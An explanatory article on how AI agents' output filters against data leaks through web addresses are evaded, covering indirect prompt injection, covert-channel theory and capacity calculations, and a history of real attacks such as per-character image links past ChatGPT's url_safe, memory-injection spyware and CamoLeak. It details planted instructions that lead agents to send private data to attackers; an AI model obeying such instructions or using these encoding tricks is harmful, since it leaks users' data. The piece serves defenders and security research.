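# Leaking data one character at a time and through manipulated links: how AI agents' output filters are evaded

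## How an AI agent can leak data through a web address

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as opening web pages or reading email, on a user's behalf. Agents often have access to private data while reading text written by strangers, who can plant instructions in it. An agent that follows those instructions may send the data to someone who should not have it, which security engineers call exfiltration. A common method is to put the data in a URL, or web address, because requesting a page sends its address to the server that hosts it. Developers try to stop such leaks with output filters, which check what an agent writes or requests before it takes effect. Attackers have repeatedly evaded these filters. In *ZombieAgent*, an attack that the security company Radware reported to OpenAI in September 2025, ChatGPT obeyed a ban on building URLs but still leaked data by choosing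 among ready-made ones.

### Instructions and data in one stream

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop in which an agent works. The model writes out its reasoning and then a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Software around the model reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model is working from at that moment. The model then writes another call or an answer. Because the model only produces text, and the software acts on it and makes any network requests, a developer can put a filter between the two.

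The context mixes text with very different levels of authority: the developer's rules, the user's request, and whatever the tools have returned. Lan and colleagues call this context flattening. The model has little basis for giving a paragraph from an unknown website less weight than the user's own words. David C attributes this problem to how models work in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model only predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

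He compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database cannot run the surname as a command, whatever it contains. This fix isn't available for language models, because they receive instructions and data through the same channel.

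Indirect prompt injection exploits this gap. An attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. David C gives the example of a job candidate who adds hidden text to a CV, telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. Greshake and colleagues list other routes, including web pages returned by a search, emails that an assistant processes, and passages that a user copies from a website and pastes into the chat. When the researchers put invisible instructions on a web page, Microsoft's Bing Chat followed them while reading the page from the browser's sidebar.

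Developers can make this less likely by training a model to rank the user's instructions above anything in a document, marking outside text as data, or scanning it for suspicious phrases. David C accepts that some of these measures help, but thinks the problem may never be fully solved. That judgement is based on how current models work and may not hold for all future ones. An attacker only needs to succeed occasionally, though. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, dismisses products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because a malicious instruction can be phrased in endless ways and an attacker can keep trying.

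### What a URL carries

*Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the Internet standard for addresses, divides an address into parts. The host (`example.com` in the standard's own example) identifies the site to contact. The path (`/over/there`) identifies the item the visitor wants from it. The query (`name=ferret`), which follows a question mark, adds details, usually as named parameters such as a search term or a page number. The fragment (`nose`) points to a place within the page. Browsers send the server everything in the address except the fragment.

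Almost any text fits into a path or a query. Characters that would break the format are written as a percent sign and two digits or letters, so a file called "Laguna Beach" becomes `Laguna%20Beach`. Length is not a serious limit either, because the web's technical standards recommend that systems handle addresses of at least 8,000 bytes (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026, *The HTTP QUERY Method*), enough for about a thousand words of English.

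Browsers and agents normally fetch a page with a type of request called GET. The standards class GET as "safe", meaning only that the client is not asking the server to change anything. A GET request can still reveal the client's secrets if the web address contains them. An agent whose only tool reads web pages can therefore send data to any site it can read from.

The owner of the site needs no special equipment to collect that data. According to Apache's *Log Files*, part of the manual for a widely used web server program, the server's access log records every request it processes. A typical line gives the client's network address, the time to the second, the path and query, and a code showing whether the request succeeded. The log includes failed requests, so an attacker does not have to put a page at the address. In the simplest leak, hidden text tells the agent to open a page on the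 attacker's site with the user's email address as a query parameter, and the attacker then reads the email address in the log.

Web developers knew long before AI agents existed that they should not put secrets in web addresses. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that browsers may save query strings in their history and pass them on to other sites. In June 2026, Reschke and colleagues published a new type of request that carries the query in the message body, partly because systems are more likely to log addresses than bodies. This protects users from careless logging by an honest site, but not from an attacker who owns the server and can read the body as well.

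### Three ways to set off the request

In the most direct case, the agent opens the page itself, and the request usually comes from the AI company's machines rather than the user's. In Radware's attack, the data left through OpenAI's servers before the user saw any of the content, so the user had nothing to notice or refuse.

Private data can also leak through the address of an image. Chat programs commonly display answers written in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and pictures. A picture in Markdown consists of a caption and an address, and the user's browser fetches the file from that address as soon as the answer appears. If hidden instructions get the model to put private data in the address, the data leaks without the user clicking anything. The security researcher Johann Rehberger first reported this problem to OpenAI in early 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains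 URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Radware also tried images in 2025, but found them less reliable and easier to block than having ChatGPT open the page.

The remaining method requires the user to click an ordinary link. The model appends the data to the link's address, and the security company PromptArmor explains that the data leaves when the user clicks. Users may well click because the link comes from their own assistant, and Greshake and colleagues point out that a link's visible text can hide its address.

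These routes pass through different software, so a developer has to guard each one. For example, a rule about images in the user's browser has no effect on a page that the agent opens from a data centre, and a check on the agent's browsing tool does not cover a link that the user clicks.

### The attacker's position

Lan and colleagues describe an attacker who controls some content on the public web and a server that collects incoming requests, but has no access to the agent's code, the user's encrypted traffic or the chat itself. The attacker doesn't need to know which model is running, what rules the developer gave it or what the user has said before. The attacker can also plant text without owning a website, perhaps through an advertisement or a comment on someone else's page. But the attacker gets limited feedback, mainly from the server's log. David C thinks this could help defenders,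 because attackers will probably have to refine an attack over several tries, and failed tool calls may reveal them.

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry data. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft.

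This test is hard to pass. An email account supplies both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to it. Willison also cites a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that met all three conditions by itself, because it could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes. He counts any tool that can make a web request as a way out for data, including one that only offers the user a link. The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still follow a planted instruction to give its user a false summary, one of several other harms that Greshake and colleagues describe.

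Willison argues in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, his running record of such cases, that the route for sending data out is generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove. Companies have mostly reached the same conclusion. An email assistant needs access to email, and a research assistant has to read pages by unknown authors, so when researchers report a leak, companies usually close the route by which the data left.

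### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer at the company Tymshare in the 1970s. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. That directory also contained the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the billing records were lost.

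Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, with no way to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user who wanted output in a certain file would give the compiler a token for that file, and the compiler would use that token instead of its own permission.

An AI agent can be made to use its user's authority to carry out a request from a web page. Lan and colleagues note that this differs from the classic confused deputy problem because the uncertainty is more about what the user meant than about whom the agent serves. A user who says "summarise this page" has asked the agent to read the page, not to follow instructions in it, but the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers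 to limit what a confused model can do.

Hardy also described his colleagues' attempts to solve the problem with rules. Checking for the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have prevented legitimate uses. Each new permission created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. Eventually, the conditions for opening a file took fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write down.

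### Four kinds of output filter

Most output filters are rules of this sort. Their main advantage is that they run as ordinary code outside the model, so even if a planted instruction misleads the model, it cannot change how the filter compares an address with a list. The rules differ in what they test.

A filter can check whether a site is trusted by refusing any host that is not on an allowlist. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, limits outgoing web traffic to listed sites by default. For images, a web page can give the browser a content security policy, a rule about which sites it may load resources from. Microsoft used one to protect Bing Chat in May 2023. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) raises two objections to such lists. First, many reputable sites offer redirects, which send the visitor on to another address, so a request can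 start at a trusted site and finish at the attacker's. Second, strict lists set off frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

Another kind of filter checks whether the agent built the address itself, regardless of which site it leads to. It refuses any address that the model has composed or altered, which blocks the simple leak in which the model adds data to the end of a link. ChatGPT had a rule like this when Radware tested it, and could open an address only if it was exactly as received.

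A filter can also check where an address came from, since an attacker may have supplied even an address that the agent copied faithfully. The web-fetching tool that Anthropic released for developers in September 2025 accepted only addresses that had already appeared in certain places, such as the user's messages or earlier search results. Willison objected that many applications paste outside text into what the software labels a user message, so an attacker's address could enter that way. OpenAI's filter lets an agent load an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' chats, has already found that exact address in public.

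A filter can check whether a request contains something that looks secret. Companies have long used software for this, called data loss prevention, which scans outgoing traffic for data such as card numbers and passwords. In principle it can catch a leak to any site, no matter who composed the address. But it works only on secrets with a recognisable form, such as an access key for a cloud service. It can't recognise the name of the user's employer or a single letter as secret.

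## 1973 to 2022: How a choice among permitted messages carries information

A harmless-looking request for a ready-made link can still leak information to an attacker who knows which other links the agent could have opened. Computer scientists studied this kind of leak decades before language models existed and worked out how to calculate the most information it can carry.

### The confinement problem

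Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. An operating system can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but the program has to see the data it works on and may pass that data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He noted that a program that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

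His list of possible leaks begins with files and messages and moves on to subtler methods. The program's owner must get a copy of the bill, so the program can encode data in the amount. Some systems prevented one program from writing to a file while another was reading it. On those systems, a program could send a signal by opening or closing a file. A second program would try to open the same file and count a failure as a 1 and a success as a 0. A program could also send a signal by varying how much it calculated and how much it used the disk, because another program could detect the changes in the machine's speed.

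Lampson used the term "covert channel" for paths like the last one, which nobody meant to carry information. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel, because the owner is supposed to receive it. Later writers used "covert channel" more broadly, for any path that lets a program pass on information against the system's security policy. An AI agent's web request resembles the bill, since the site has to receive the request to return the page.

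The simplest rule that would guarantee confinement was total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program, but Lampson considered this impractical. He proposed that the customer should decide what goes into any channel that must stay open. For example, the customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the owner could accept or reject the job. To hide changes in the machine's speed, the operating system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity. Because this could be inefficient, Lampson suggested alternatively accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

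He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a later paper on military systems, suggests one reason. These channels are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so searching for software faults will not find them.

### Two valid versions of one message

Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, came to a similar problem through arms control. In 1983 he presented it as a story about two prisoners planning an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one, so they have to hide their plans in letters that look innocent. The problem arose in a system for checking compliance with a nuclear test ban. The country receiving the monitoring data wanted proof that nobody had forged it, and the host country wanted to be sure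 that the messages contained nothing else.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how the host's check can fail. The sender encrypts each message with a secret key, and the host has a different key that can decrypt messages but not create them. Suppose the sender secretly has two encryption keys that turn the same message into different ciphers, and the host's key decrypts both to the same text. The sender uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The receiver decrypts the cipher, encrypts the message again with each key, and sees which result matches the original cipher. The host finds the expected message and concludes that nothing is hidden in it, which Simmons says is technically true.

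In this version, sending the hidden bit weakens the protection against forgery. Simmons then showed that certain digital signatures had spare capacity because each message had a huge number of valid signatures. The hidden channel could carry as much as the open one. A week after Simmons presented the work, J. M. Pollard broke one of the two signature schemes it used, which removed the most practical example but did not affect the principle.

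The host could inspect every message perfectly and still miss the data, because the sender conveys it by choosing between two versions that would both pass. An output filter that approves links one at a time has the same weakness whenever an agent can choose among several approved links.

### How much a choice can carry

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two links can carry one bit. A choice among four can carry two, because two such questions can identify one of four possibilities, and a choice among eight can carry three. In general, one choice among N links carries up to log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the power to which 2 must be raised to give N.

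If an agent makes k choices in a row, with N links available each time, there are N × N × ... × N, or Nᵏ, possible sequences. Together the choices carry up to

log₂(Nᵏ) = k log₂ N bits.

This is a maximum, which assumes that the attacker knows what each link means, that every request arrives in order, and that the attacker cannot guess which link will come next. An attacker who prepares the links can easily meet the first condition.

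*Infranet* (Feamster, Balazinska and colleagues, 2002) used this method to help people read censored websites. A user's software requested a forbidden page by visiting a series of ordinary pages on a cooperating site. In the simplest version, following an even-numbered link sent a 0 and following an odd-numbered link sent a 1. A faster version used all n links on the page and sent log₂ n bits with each request. The censor saw only visits to permitted pages. Researchers applied the same idea to chatbots in 2023 and 2024, with one link per character.

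With 36 links, one for each letter and digit, each choice carries log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits. A nine-character name takes nine requests, which together carry 46.5 bits, enough to pick out one of about 102 trillion possible strings. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so it holds 19.9 bits. Sending it takes six requests if there are 10 links to choose from, four if there are 36, or two if there are 1,000. A yes-or-no fact, such as whether the user has a particular illness, takes one request.

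An attacker who can predict the data needs fewer requests. Infranet's servers could keep statistics on which hidden pages people wanted. Each click narrowed down an alphabetical list of those pages, in which popular pages took up more room. On two typical websites, half of the hidden requests took six clicks or fewer, and 90% took ten or fewer. Similarly, if an attacker knows that a surname is one of 1,000 common ones, the agent can identify it with two requests, each chosen from 36 links, however long the name is.

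For a defender, the number of requests matters more than the number of links. Doubling the links adds one bit to each choice, while doubling the requests doubles the total number of bits that can leak. If a filter blocked six of the 36 links, each choice would still carry 4.91 bits. Limiting the agent to three requests would cap the leak at 15.5 bits, too few for a random six-digit code but more than enough for a yes-or-no fact.

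### Repeats, order and refusals

Ordinary software can reduce these figures. A program that keeps copies of pages may not request the same page twice, so the attacker sees each link at most once. Requests sent close together may arrive in the wrong order. For six requests among 36 links, the limits work out as follows:

| What the attacker can see | Possible messages | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats and order | 36⁶ = 2,176,782,336 | 31.0 bits |
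| Order, but no repeats | 36!/30! = 1,402,410,240 | 30.4 bits |
| Neither repeats nor order | 36!/(30! × 6!) = 1,947,792 | 20.9 bits |

Without repeats, the agent has 36 links for its first choice, 35 for its second, and so on. Choosing k links from N in this way carries log₂(N!/(N−k)!) bits, where N! means N multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1. If the order is also lost, the attacker cannot distinguish the 720 ways of arranging the same six links, which removes another 9.5 bits.

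In theory, a ban on repeats therefore barely reduces how much information an agent can leak, but it does prevent simple spelling. With one link per letter, an agent could not spell "Anna", because both letters occur twice. An attacker can get around this by preparing a separate link for each character in each position, which takes 216 links for six positions. The agent then opens each link at most once. Because each address includes the character's position, the full 31.0 bits get through even if the requests arrive out of order.

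Without those extra links, an unordered set of six can still hold a six-digit code, because the set can carry 20.9 bits and the code needs 19.9. But the agent would have to convert the code into the right set of links, which is harder than spelling it out.

Refusals and errors lower the maximum rate further. If one request in five fails at random and the agent repeats each failed request until it succeeds, a nine-character name takes about eleven requests on average. Wrong characters are a bigger problem than missing ones, because the attacker may not know which ones are wrong. The agent could send every character three times and let the attacker take the majority, which corrects one error in each group of three but cuts the rate to 1.7 bits per request. Better codes need less redundancy, but all of them use some of the capacity for it.

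Feamster and colleagues considered letting cautious users reject a page that might look suspicious, and proposed an error-correcting code to repair such errors in the message. Lampson had already observed that, with a suitable code, any effect a program has on the machine, however small, can carry data reliably. Random noise therefore slows a leak but doesn't stop it. If an agent recognises the scheme and refuses to continue, the leak stops, and the attacker keeps only the data that had already arrived.

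### The rates that the Orange Book accepted

The US Defense Department adopted Lampson's less demanding alternative in its 1985 standard for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. Developers who wanted one of the higher security ratings had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. The standard's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classed rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered rates below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, since removing every slow channel could be expensive and slow the system for legitimate users. It also recommended that systems be able, where possible, to record the use of channels that might exceed one bit every ten seconds.

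These limits offer some protection for large collections of documents but little for short secrets. At one bit per second, a program can leak 10,800 bytes a day, so a megabyte would take about three months. At the same rate, the nine-character name takes 47 seconds. A random twelve-character password, drawn from the 94 printable characters on a standard keyboard, contains 78.7 bits and takes 79 seconds. Even at one bit every ten seconds, the password leaks in about 13 minutes. An agent choosing among 36 links could send the password in sixteen requests.

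If a channel is very slow, a secret that expires may still be safe. At one bit every ten seconds, a six-digit login code takes more than three minutes to leak, and it may no longer work by then. The delay gives less protection to a password or a medical fact, which stays useful for much longer.

### Data in domain-name lookups

Before a computer contacts a website, it normally looks up the site's network address through the domain name system (DNS). If the site's name ends in a domain that an attacker owns, the query reaches the attacker's name server, even when a company's own server relays it. The text in front of the domain can therefore carry data to the attacker.

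Pearson (1998), in *DNS Tunnel*, published code for this on the security mailing list Bugtraq and warned that a common firewall arrangement was no longer enough. Vixie (2000), in *FYI*, explained that changing the firewall would not help, because it has to let lookups through in some form unless the machines behind it are completely cut off from the internet. The technique became widely known after Dan Kaminsky's talk at the Defcon security conference in 2004, according to *DNS Tunneling*, a website about it. Researchers found it again in AI agents in 2026.

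These early tools wrote the data into the name. Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, also considered an attacker who uses a fixed set of names as an alphabet. A hijacked computer could leak one bit each day by looking up one of two ordinary-looking names, and nobody could recognise the leak from a single query.

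Searching for strange names is not much better, because ordinary software, including backup and music programs, produces long and unreadable names. On one day in 2011, computers at a US national laboratory made 76,523 lookups in which the part before the registered domain was at least 100 bytes long.

### Measuring the leak instead of looking for the secret

Paxson and colleagues estimated how much information all the queries from one computer to one domain could contain. They compressed the sequence of names without losing any data and used the compressed size as an upper limit. They did the same for the type and timing of the queries. Timing alone could convey roughly ten bits per query if the computer sends about one query a second and the attacker can measure the delays to a thousandth of a second.

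In 230 billion lookups, the method detected 59 confirmed tunnels. With an alarm set at 4 kilobytes a day for each computer and domain, a company's security staff would have had a manageable one or two cases to investigate each week. But 4 kilobytes a day is enough to leak about 1,600 six-digit codes. The method also doesn't cover an attacker who spreads the data across several domains.

Borders and Prakash (2008), in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, had taken a similar approach to web requests. Their program predicted each request from the pages the browser had already received and counted only what it could not predict, whereas data loss prevention software searches for known secrets. The program counted an unfamiliar address as new information from the user's side. For a link on the last page loaded, it counted only log₂ n bits, where n was the number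 of links the user could have chosen. Images that the browser loads automatically added nothing to the count unless some were missing or out of order. Leaving out an image can carry up to one bit, and reordering n images can carry up to log₂(n!) bits.

In half an hour of reading blogs, a browser sent 191 requests totalling 108,565 bytes. The program counted 351 of those bytes as possible leakage and discounted the rest. Counts were much higher for pages that built their links with scripts, because the program could not read those links in advance. But even 351 bytes could hold about 60 names of nine characters each. A rule that stops an agent from building URLs has a similar effect to this discount. It removes the part of a request that could hold a whole document, but the agent can still leak up to log₂ n bits each time it chooses one of n links.

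## 2023 and 2024: Image leaks in chatbots and the first link checks

In April 2023, Johann Rehberger told Microsoft and OpenAI that text on a web page could make their chatbots hide a user's conversation in the address of an image and send it to a stranger. Microsoft had fixed Bing Chat by mid-June. OpenAI at first declined to change ChatGPT, but in December it introduced url_safe, a check on each image address. On the day he noticed the check, Rehberger got two letters past it by giving each letter its own address.

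### How the image leak worked

Bing Chat could answer questions about the page open in the user's browser. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes how Rehberger put instructions into the text of such a page, where a stranger could have added them as a comment or an advertisement. The model read the instructions with the rest of the page and followed them. It chatted normally for two more turns, then summarised the page and the conversation. It wrote the summary, along with a secret from further down the page, into the address of a Markdown image on Rehberger's server. Bing Chat's software turned the Markdown into HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. The browser then requested the image, which recorded the data in Rehberger's log.

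The user did not have to click because browsers load images automatically. Most web pages contain images from several servers, so asking permission for each one would make browsing impractical. The HTML did not distinguish images that Microsoft had chosen from images that the model had added on a stranger's instructions.

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found the same leak in ChatGPT a few days before Rehberger and described it in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. In his version, a website secretly added instructions to any text a visitor copied, and the visitor then pasted them into ChatGPT. The image was a single transparent pixel. The instructions could also make ChatGPT add one to every later answer, so that each new message leaked as well. The attack was unreliable because ChatGPT's answers varied between attempts. Samoilenko found it easy to leak the user's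 last message or a piece of code, but very difficult to leak passwords and access keys.

Plugins let ChatGPT read websites and video transcripts, so the user no longer had to paste anything. Rehberger pointed this out to OpenAI. According to his 2023 post *ChatGPT Plugins*, the company replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes.

### Repairs at Microsoft, Anthropic and Google

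Microsoft fixed the leak with a content security policy that let Bing Chat load images from only a few sites, all Microsoft's own. Rehberger wrote at the time that Microsoft notified him of the fix on 15 June 2023, although Embrace The Red later dated it to May. His old attacks no longer worked, and he could see that the policy was part of the reason, because a website has to send its policy to every visitor's browser.

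Anthropic fixed this differently in July 2023. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* reports that Claude stopped loading Markdown images automatically and instead showed a button to load them. This ended the automatic leak within two weeks of Rehberger's report, but users had to judge whether an image was safe.

When Google's Bard gained access to users' email and documents that autumn, it already had a content security policy that allowed images from any address under google.com. Google also let the public run small programs at such addresses. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* explains how Rehberger used one of these programs to save whatever data arrived in an image request. The browser loaded the image because it came from an approved site. Google confirmed a fix a month after his report. The policy had not changed and images still appeared, so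 Rehberger inferred that Google had begun to filter data out of image addresses.

A content security policy therefore works only if outsiders cannot collect data at any of the listed sites. This was easier to verify for Microsoft's short list of specific hosts than for all of google.com.

### OpenAI's url_safe

ChatGPT remained vulnerable to the original attack for most of 2023. SecurityWeek reported that on 12 December Rehberger published details of a custom version of ChatGPT that offered to play tic-tac-toe, asked for the user's email address and password, and sent both to his server through an image. OpenAI introduced url_safe later that month.

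Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes what Rehberger could observe of the link check. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT web page sent the image's URL to OpenAI's server, which replied that the URL was safe or unsafe. If it was unsafe, the page didn't load the image, so the browser never contacted the attacker's server. In one test, OpenAI's server rejected a URL that contained an email address.

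Unlike Microsoft's policy, which checked only the site, url_safe checked the complete address. This let ChatGPT keep showing some images from arbitrary sites and gave OpenAI a record of attempted leaks. But the rules stayed on OpenAI's servers, so outsiders could only guess at them by testing. Rehberger wondered whether OpenAI was looking addresses up in Bing's web index, and hoped it was not relying on a language model alone.

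Another weakness was that each app had to request the decision from OpenAI's server and then enforce it. The iPhone app did not request it, so the original attack still worked there. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had chosen this design for speed, since ChatGPT displays an answer while the model is still generating it. He suggested moving the whole check to the server, where it would protect every app.

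He nevertheless called url_safe a step in the right direction. Willison (2023), however, called it "a half-baked solution" in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a short comment on Rehberger's post. Willison expected attackers to get data past it in filenames or in subdomains, the optional labels in front of a site's main name.

### One address for each letter

For his own bypass, Rehberger created a separate image address for each of the 26 letters and ten digits. To send a word, ChatGPT displayed the matching images one after another, and Rehberger could read the word in the server's log. The addresses were fixed in advance, with no data hidden inside them, and each looked like the address of any small picture.

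Only nine of the 36 addresses passed url_safe. Rehberger could not tell why it accepted the address for "a" and rejected the one for "d". He still sent "hi" as two requests. With nine usable links, each request can carry up to 3.2 bits, compared with 5.2 bits for all 36, so blocking three quarters of the addresses slowed the leak but did not stop it.

He thought the method had practical limits. It was slow and sent very little data, the user might notice a string of odd pictures, and OpenAI might notice a burst of similar addresses in its records. In 2026 he recalled raising two other obstacles in 2023. A browser keeps copies of images it has already loaded, so the server would receive only one "l" from "hello", and requests may arrive out of order.

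Rehberger suggested that OpenAI allow only one image per answer, or a few at most. This limit does not depend on recognising a suspicious address.

### Any address already in the conversation

The security company Imperva worked out more of url_safe's rules in 2024. By then, according to Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, ChatGPT opened a page or displayed an image only if its address had already appeared in the conversation. Imperva's researcher sent strings to url_safe and concluded that it was essentially running a text search. A string passed if it occurred anywhere in what the user had supplied, even if it was not a valid address.

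There were exceptions for any address at openai.com and for a site's main domain without a path or query, both of which passed. New subdomains generally failed, which blocked one of the places where Willison had expected attackers to hide data.

The rule blocked the original attack because adding a password to an address creates a new address that isn't already in the conversation. But the attacker's instructions are also part of the conversation, so the attacker could get an address approved by including it in those instructions. Imperva's researcher listed one address per character in ChatGPT's custom instructions, which hold a user's preferences for every chat. An attacker could have altered these through other flaws Imperva had found. The researcher then read the stolen text from the order in which the image requests arrived.

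A text search also accepts part of an address. The researcher could therefore replace the list with one long address containing every character, which ChatGPT cut off at a different point for each character it sent. Imperva still thought OpenAI was moving in the right direction and that extracting large amounts of data unnoticed had become "significantly harder".

### Schwartzman's questions and postal codes

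In June 2024, Gregory Schwartzman, a computer scientist at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, applied the same reasoning to the tool ChatGPT used to open web pages, in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*. He assumed that an attacker could persuade someone to paste in a long text, such as computer code, with instructions buried in it. ChatGPT would refuse to put the user's age into a web address, but it would open whichever of several complete addresses matched the user's age range.

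Schwartzman described this as querying the data instead of leaking it directly. ChatGPT could infer an answer the user had never stated, such as an age range from a remark about leaving school that day or retiring in five years.

His second attack sent longer values, such as a seven-digit postal code. It relied on the weakness that Imperva described, which was that ChatGPT would also open a shortened form of any address in the prompt. Where ChatGPT cut the address off indicated a digit. ChatGPT would not open the same address twice, probably because it kept copies of pages, so Schwartzman supplied a different address for each position in the number, which also allowed for repeated digits. The model made mistakes when it worked out the cuts itself, so he had it run a short program to do this.

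ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited this attack to ten characters per prompt. Opening several pages also took longer than opening one, which gave an attentive user a chance to stop the attack. A small box above the answer showed that ChatGPT had opened a page, but only after it had sent the request. Schwartzman thought a more careful check could stop ChatGPT from opening shortened addresses. That would have ended the second attack in this form, but not the first, which used only complete addresses.

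OpenAI's bug-reporting programme classed Schwartzman's report as not applicable. MITRE found the report interesting but would not add the flaw to its public list of vulnerabilities, because it was in a web service that customers do not control. Schwartzman then published the attack. He recommended that ChatGPT stop opening arbitrary addresses supplied by users. If OpenAI kept the feature, he expected a permanent "cat and mouse game" between new filters and new leaks.

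Schwartzman's pessimism is compatible with Imperva's more favourable verdict, because Imperva was judging how hard it had become to steal a lot of data undetected, while Schwartzman was concerned with details such as an age or a postal code, which can be leaked in a few requests. Rehberger likewise told a conference in April 2024 that url_safe still let some data out. In his slides, *New Important Instructions* (Rehberger, 2024), he added that prompt injection had no deterministic solution and might never have one.

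### Memory and the apps without url_safe

OpenAI's new Android and macOS apps for ChatGPT shipped without url_safe, as the iPhone app had. The missing check became more serious after ChatGPT gained a long-term memory in 2024. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* demonstrates an attack on the macOS app in which a web page got ChatGPT to store an instruction in its memory. From then on, ChatGPT added an invisible image to its answers in every new chat, and each image sent the latest messages to Rehberger's server. The attacker didn't need a separate link for each character, because the app did not check addresses.

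Rehberger reported in May 2024 that web pages could write to ChatGPT's memory, but OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He sent a full demonstration of the leak in June, and OpenAI fixed the app in September. The fix stopped images from carrying the data out, but web pages could still write to the memory.

With that route closed, Rehberger looked for ways past url_safe itself and presented them at the Black Hat Europe conference in December. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, his written account, explains that url_safe completely trusted certain sites, including some that host material for the public. A leak needed a trusted site that accepted data in an ordinary page request and let the attacker read it afterwards, for instance in a log, and Rehberger found several. ChatGPT could then write whole messages into an address, as it had before url_safe existed,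 which was much faster than spelling them out one character at a time. The bypass resembled his attack on Bard the year before.

He reported the problem to OpenAI in October 2024 and advised it to stop ChatGPT from using tools automatically once a chat contained untrusted text. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI blocked the bypasses from the talk around August 2025. Meanwhile, Tenable (2025) had found another trusted route, through links at bing.com.

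### The same leak in other products

Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, lists eleven products where he had found the image leak, including Google's NotebookLM, Discord and GitHub Copilot Chat. He considered it one of the most common security flaws in applications built on language models. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, attributed the flaw to the combination he later named the lethal trifecta, with Markdown images as the channel for sending data out. GitHub closed that channel by blocking images from untrusted sites.

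Some companies did not accept at first that they had a problem. The writing-assistant company Writer told PromptArmor on 5 December 2023 that it saw no security issue, but blocked leaks through images two weeks later. Willison noted in December 2024 that the AI company xAI had closed all of Rehberger's reports about flaws in its chatbot Grok as "informational", even though he had spent several weeks answering its questions. But by early 2025 Willison had counted 14 products with data leaks of this general kind, and their developers had promptly fixed almost all of them.

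Each repair covered only one product, and sometimes only one app or one type of content. Anthropic fixed an image leak in Claude's iPhone app in December 2024, more than a year after Claude's website had stopped loading images automatically. In May 2026, ChatGPT was still automatically loading images from pages it had summarised, according to The Hacker News (2026).

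## 2025 to January 2026: Leaks through sites the filter trusts

After 2023, several AI companies stopped the simple image leak by letting their chatbots load images only from approved sites. Researchers then found ways around such rules in products from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft, Salesforce, Superhuman and Anthropic. In each case, the agent's request went to a site the filter trusted, but the attacker still received the data. In the attacks on GitHub's and OpenAI's products, the trusted site accepted only ready-made links, so the researchers used these links to spell out the data one character at a time.

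### CamoLeak: GitHub's signed image links

GitHub is a website where developers store code and discuss changes to it. Its assistant, Copilot Chat, has the same access as the developer using it, including to private projects. In June 2025 Omer Mayraz, of the security company Legit Security, found a way to make Copilot Chat leak the contents of those projects.

In Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, Mayraz describes an attack that begins with a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. GitHub lets people put hidden comments in a pull request's description, and Mayraz wrote instructions in one. Visitors to the page could not see the instructions, but Copilot Chat followed them for any user who asked it about the pull request. In his first version, Copilot wrote private data into a link, and the data leaked when the user clicked it. To leak data without a click, he needed an image, but GitHub's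 content security policy blocked images from any site that GitHub did not own.

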